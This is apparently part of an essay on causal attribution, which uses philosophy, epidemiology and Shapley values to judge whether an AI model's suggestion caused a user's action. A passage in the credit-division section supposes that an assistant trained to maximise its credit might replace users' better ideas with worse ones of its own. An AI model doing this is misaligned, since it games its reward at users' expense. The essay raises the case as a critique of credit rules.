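*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury law, and gives an example where it fails. An assassin poisons a drink, and a backup assassin would have poisoned it if the first had not. The victim would have died either way, so the test implies that the poisoner didn't cause the death. Similarly, if the assistant's suggestion led the user to write a list on Monday, the suggestion still caused that list, even if a friend planned to recommend one on Tuesday.

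*Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001, revised 2024) explains a solution that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973. In Lewis's account, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. Suppose the friend hears on Monday night that the user has started a list, and so says nothing. From then on, whether the manager gets a list depends on the draft, and the draft depended on the suggestion, so the suggestion was a cause.

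This solution fails if nothing stops the backup. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock smashes it, and Billy's arrives a moment later. The smashing doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's rock is already on its way.

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) therefore considers what would have happened if each possible cause had been slightly different. If Suzy had aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have broken differently, but a change to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. In the manager example, the assistant's suggestion is the cause if the user would have written two pages had the assistant recommended two, but would have ignored the same change in the friend's advice. Randomly suggesting Tuesday or Thursday tests for this kind of dependence, but only across a group.

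Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, instead describe each situation with equations. Let A be 1 if the assistant's suggestion leads to a list, F be 1 if the friend's advice does, and L be 1 if the manager gets one. With the friend as a backup,

F = (friend gives the advice) and not A

L = A or F

To test whether the assistant's suggestion caused the list, we hold F at its actual value of 0 and remove the suggestion. The list then disappears, so the suggestion was a cause. To test the friend's advice, we hold A at 1 and remove the advice. The list remains, so the advice wasn't a cause.

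The theories differ more when both pieces of advice take effect together and either would have been enough. The but-for test identifies no cause. Halpern and Pearl count both as causes, just as they count both matches when two arsonists each drop one and either would burn down the forest. Lewis sets such cases aside because people have no clear opinion about them. Halpern's later definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses, allows other factors to be held fixed only at their actual values, so the two matches together are a cause but neither is a cause alone.

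To tell a backup from a joint cause, a researcher needs evidence of which advice took effect. Halpern and Pearl compare this to a shooting, where the side the bullet entered can show who fired the fatal shot. For the task list, the evidence might be a detail that only one adviser mentioned, such as keeping it to one page. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that we should treat a possible cause as a backup only if independent evidence supports this. So the assistant's advice coming first is a poor reason to dismiss the friend's. The user's account may not help much either, since people often forget where they got an idea.

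### Acting sooner

Suppose the user brings a list in March but would otherwise have brought one in April. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case, in which heavy rain delays a forest fire from May to June. By their definition, the rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May but didn't cause there to be a fire. Likewise, the suggestion caused the user to bring the list in March rather than April but didn't cause there to be a list. Lewis's later theory would count the suggestion as a cause of the list, because it changed when the user brought it. Critics object that by this standard the rain is a cause of the fire.

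*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains the separate terms epidemiologists have for the two ways of counting. In an *etiologic case*, the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur when it did. In an *excess case*, it was necessary for the disease to occur at all by the end of the study. The user who acts a month early is an etiologic case in any study, but an excess case only if the detection window ends before April.

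A longer window can therefore make an effect disappear. Suppose 42% of users with the suggestion and 30% of those without it have brought a list after two weeks, but both figures are 45% after three months. By then there are no net excess cases, yet at least 12% of users acted sooner because of the suggestion. *Causal models in epidemiology* warns that standard calculations generally underestimate how many cases an exposure contributed to, mainly because they can't account for cases that it only brought forward. It's better to report both rates at several times. Whether acting a month sooner matters is a separate question, but it may matter a lot to someone who is close to resigning.

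### Resolve and leading questions

Suppose the user had already thought of bringing a list but wouldn't have done so without the assistant's encouragement. The encouragement was a cause of the action, although the idea came from the user. Some philosophers make this explicit by stating the alternatives they are comparing. The encouragement, rather than silence, caused the user to bring a list rather than nothing, but it didn't cause the user to choose a list rather than a phone call.

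In Halpern and Pearl's framework, the user's idea and the encouragement are both causes, like two matches that are both needed to start a fire. But the result depends on what the researcher includes in the model. A researcher who treats the user's idea as background, as most people treat oxygen when explaining a fire, will find that only the encouragement was a cause. Halpern and Pearl consider this an advantage, because people who disagree about causes can then debate which model describes the situation better.

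A user who asks a leading question, such as "Should I give her a list?", helps cause the suggestion, but the assistant's answer can still matter. If a neutral reply would have left the user undecided, the agreement made a difference. If the user would have kept asking until some assistant agreed, this agreement affected only when the user acted. To measure the influence of agreement, a researcher could randomise whether the assistant agrees or neutrally describes the advantages and disadvantages. If the researcher withheld the reply instead, the comparison would also include the effect of getting no answer.

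When the user and assistant build the plan together, even the goal may change. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) traces how each side directly or indirectly shapes goals over a conversation. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), that study's results suggest that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on small decisions, which users don't always notice. In the manager example, the user may have decided to complain about the workload while the assistant chose what went on the list. Removing the assistant's third message would change the user's fourth, so the rest of the conversation can't be held fixed for comparison.

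### Dividing the credit

If two contributions were both necessary, the but-for test gives each of them full credit, which adds up to 200%. If either alone would have been enough, the test gives neither any credit. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both results. It is the amount a contributor adds when contributors are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

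Here are invented rates for users who hear about the list from a friend, the assistant, both or neither.

| Source of advice | Users who bring a list |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Friend only | 30% |
| Assistant only | 26% |
| Both | 42% |

Together, the friend and the assistant add 32 points. The assistant adds 16 if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 14. The friend adds 20 if first and 16 if second, for a share of 18, and the two shares add up to 32. This method is useful for a company that wants to compare many sources of advice without counting any effect twice.

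*SAVOIR* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide credit among the utterances in a dialogue, lists four properties that make the method attractive:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Equal contributors get equal shares.
- A contributor who adds nothing gets nothing.
- Shares in separate outcomes can be added together.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties, which is a strong argument for it, but only for someone who wants all four. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that under a rule with these properties, credit can't depend on unused routes to the same result. A friend who could easily have given the same advice but didn't therefore gets no credit and doesn't reduce the assistant's share.

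They also show that such credit can reward bad choices. Suppose the user's own plan would save ten hours a week without help, while a plan from the assistant would save one. The assistant would get no credit for supporting the first plan and one hour's credit for the second. Training an assistant to maximise its credit could therefore teach it to replace users' good ideas with worse ones of its own.

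Dropping the fourth property lets a rule avoid this problem, but several rules then satisfy the remaining requirements that Doron-Arad and Mossel consider. One such rule divides the credit equally among everyone who could have contributed to some version of the result. They compare this rule to academic citations and lists of software dependencies, which acknowledge earlier work without giving it a numerical weight.

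There is also an argument that no division of credit is correct. If a list requires both the user's idea and the assistant's encouragement, each gets half the credit. If either would have been enough, each still gets half, even though losing one contribution would prevent the list in the first case and change nothing in the second. The shares also depend on how the contributions are counted. Counting the user's idea and the user's courage as two necessary contributions cuts the assistant's share from a half to a third, although the events are the same.

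Dividing credit among the turns of a conversation is harder still. Ten turns have 1,024 combinations, and the exact calculation requires estimating what the user would have done after each combination. Many combinations make no sense, such as those with an answer but not its question.

A numerical share may also fail to measure what people mean by credit. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) cites research in which people judged ownership of work made with AI partly by originality, effort and control. *When No One Owns the Judgment* points out that a record of who contributed what doesn't settle who is to blame if the plan goes wrong. Blame depends on the duties and expectations of the people involved.

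### One user or a group

The experiment supports a fairly strong claim about the group. Of the 500 users who saw the suggestion, 210 brought a list, about 60 more than would have done so without it. Apart from sampling error, at least about 60 of the 210 therefore acted because of the suggestion, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) make the same distinction for judges in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, explaining that epidemiology focuses on whether something can cause a disease rather than whether it caused one person's illness.

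For one user, the experiment can give at most a range of probabilities that the suggestion caused the action, and only if nothing marks that user as unusual. The lower limit is 1 − p₀/p₁, so it passes 50% when the suggestion more than doubles the rate of action. Courts have often used this doubling as a threshold for legal responsibility. The task-list suggestion multiplied the rate by only 1.4. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, explains that a ratio below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely, because the formula gives only a lower limit.

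The case for crediting an action to a suggestion is stronger when few people would have taken that action unaided. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians chose the AI's recommended plan more than three times as often when they saw the recommendation. If a physician saw it and chose that plan, there is at least about a 70% chance that they would otherwise have chosen a different one.

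Details about the user can matter more than any of these figures. If the overworked user had written, "She asked me for a list last week", the suggestion would probably have been unnecessary, whatever the average effect. If the user had written, "I'd never have thought of putting it on paper", that would strengthen the case that the suggestion influenced them, though people can be wrong about what they would have done. Without such evidence, a researcher can report that the user saw the suggestion and later brought a matching list, and that the chance the suggestion was necessary is between 29% and 100%.
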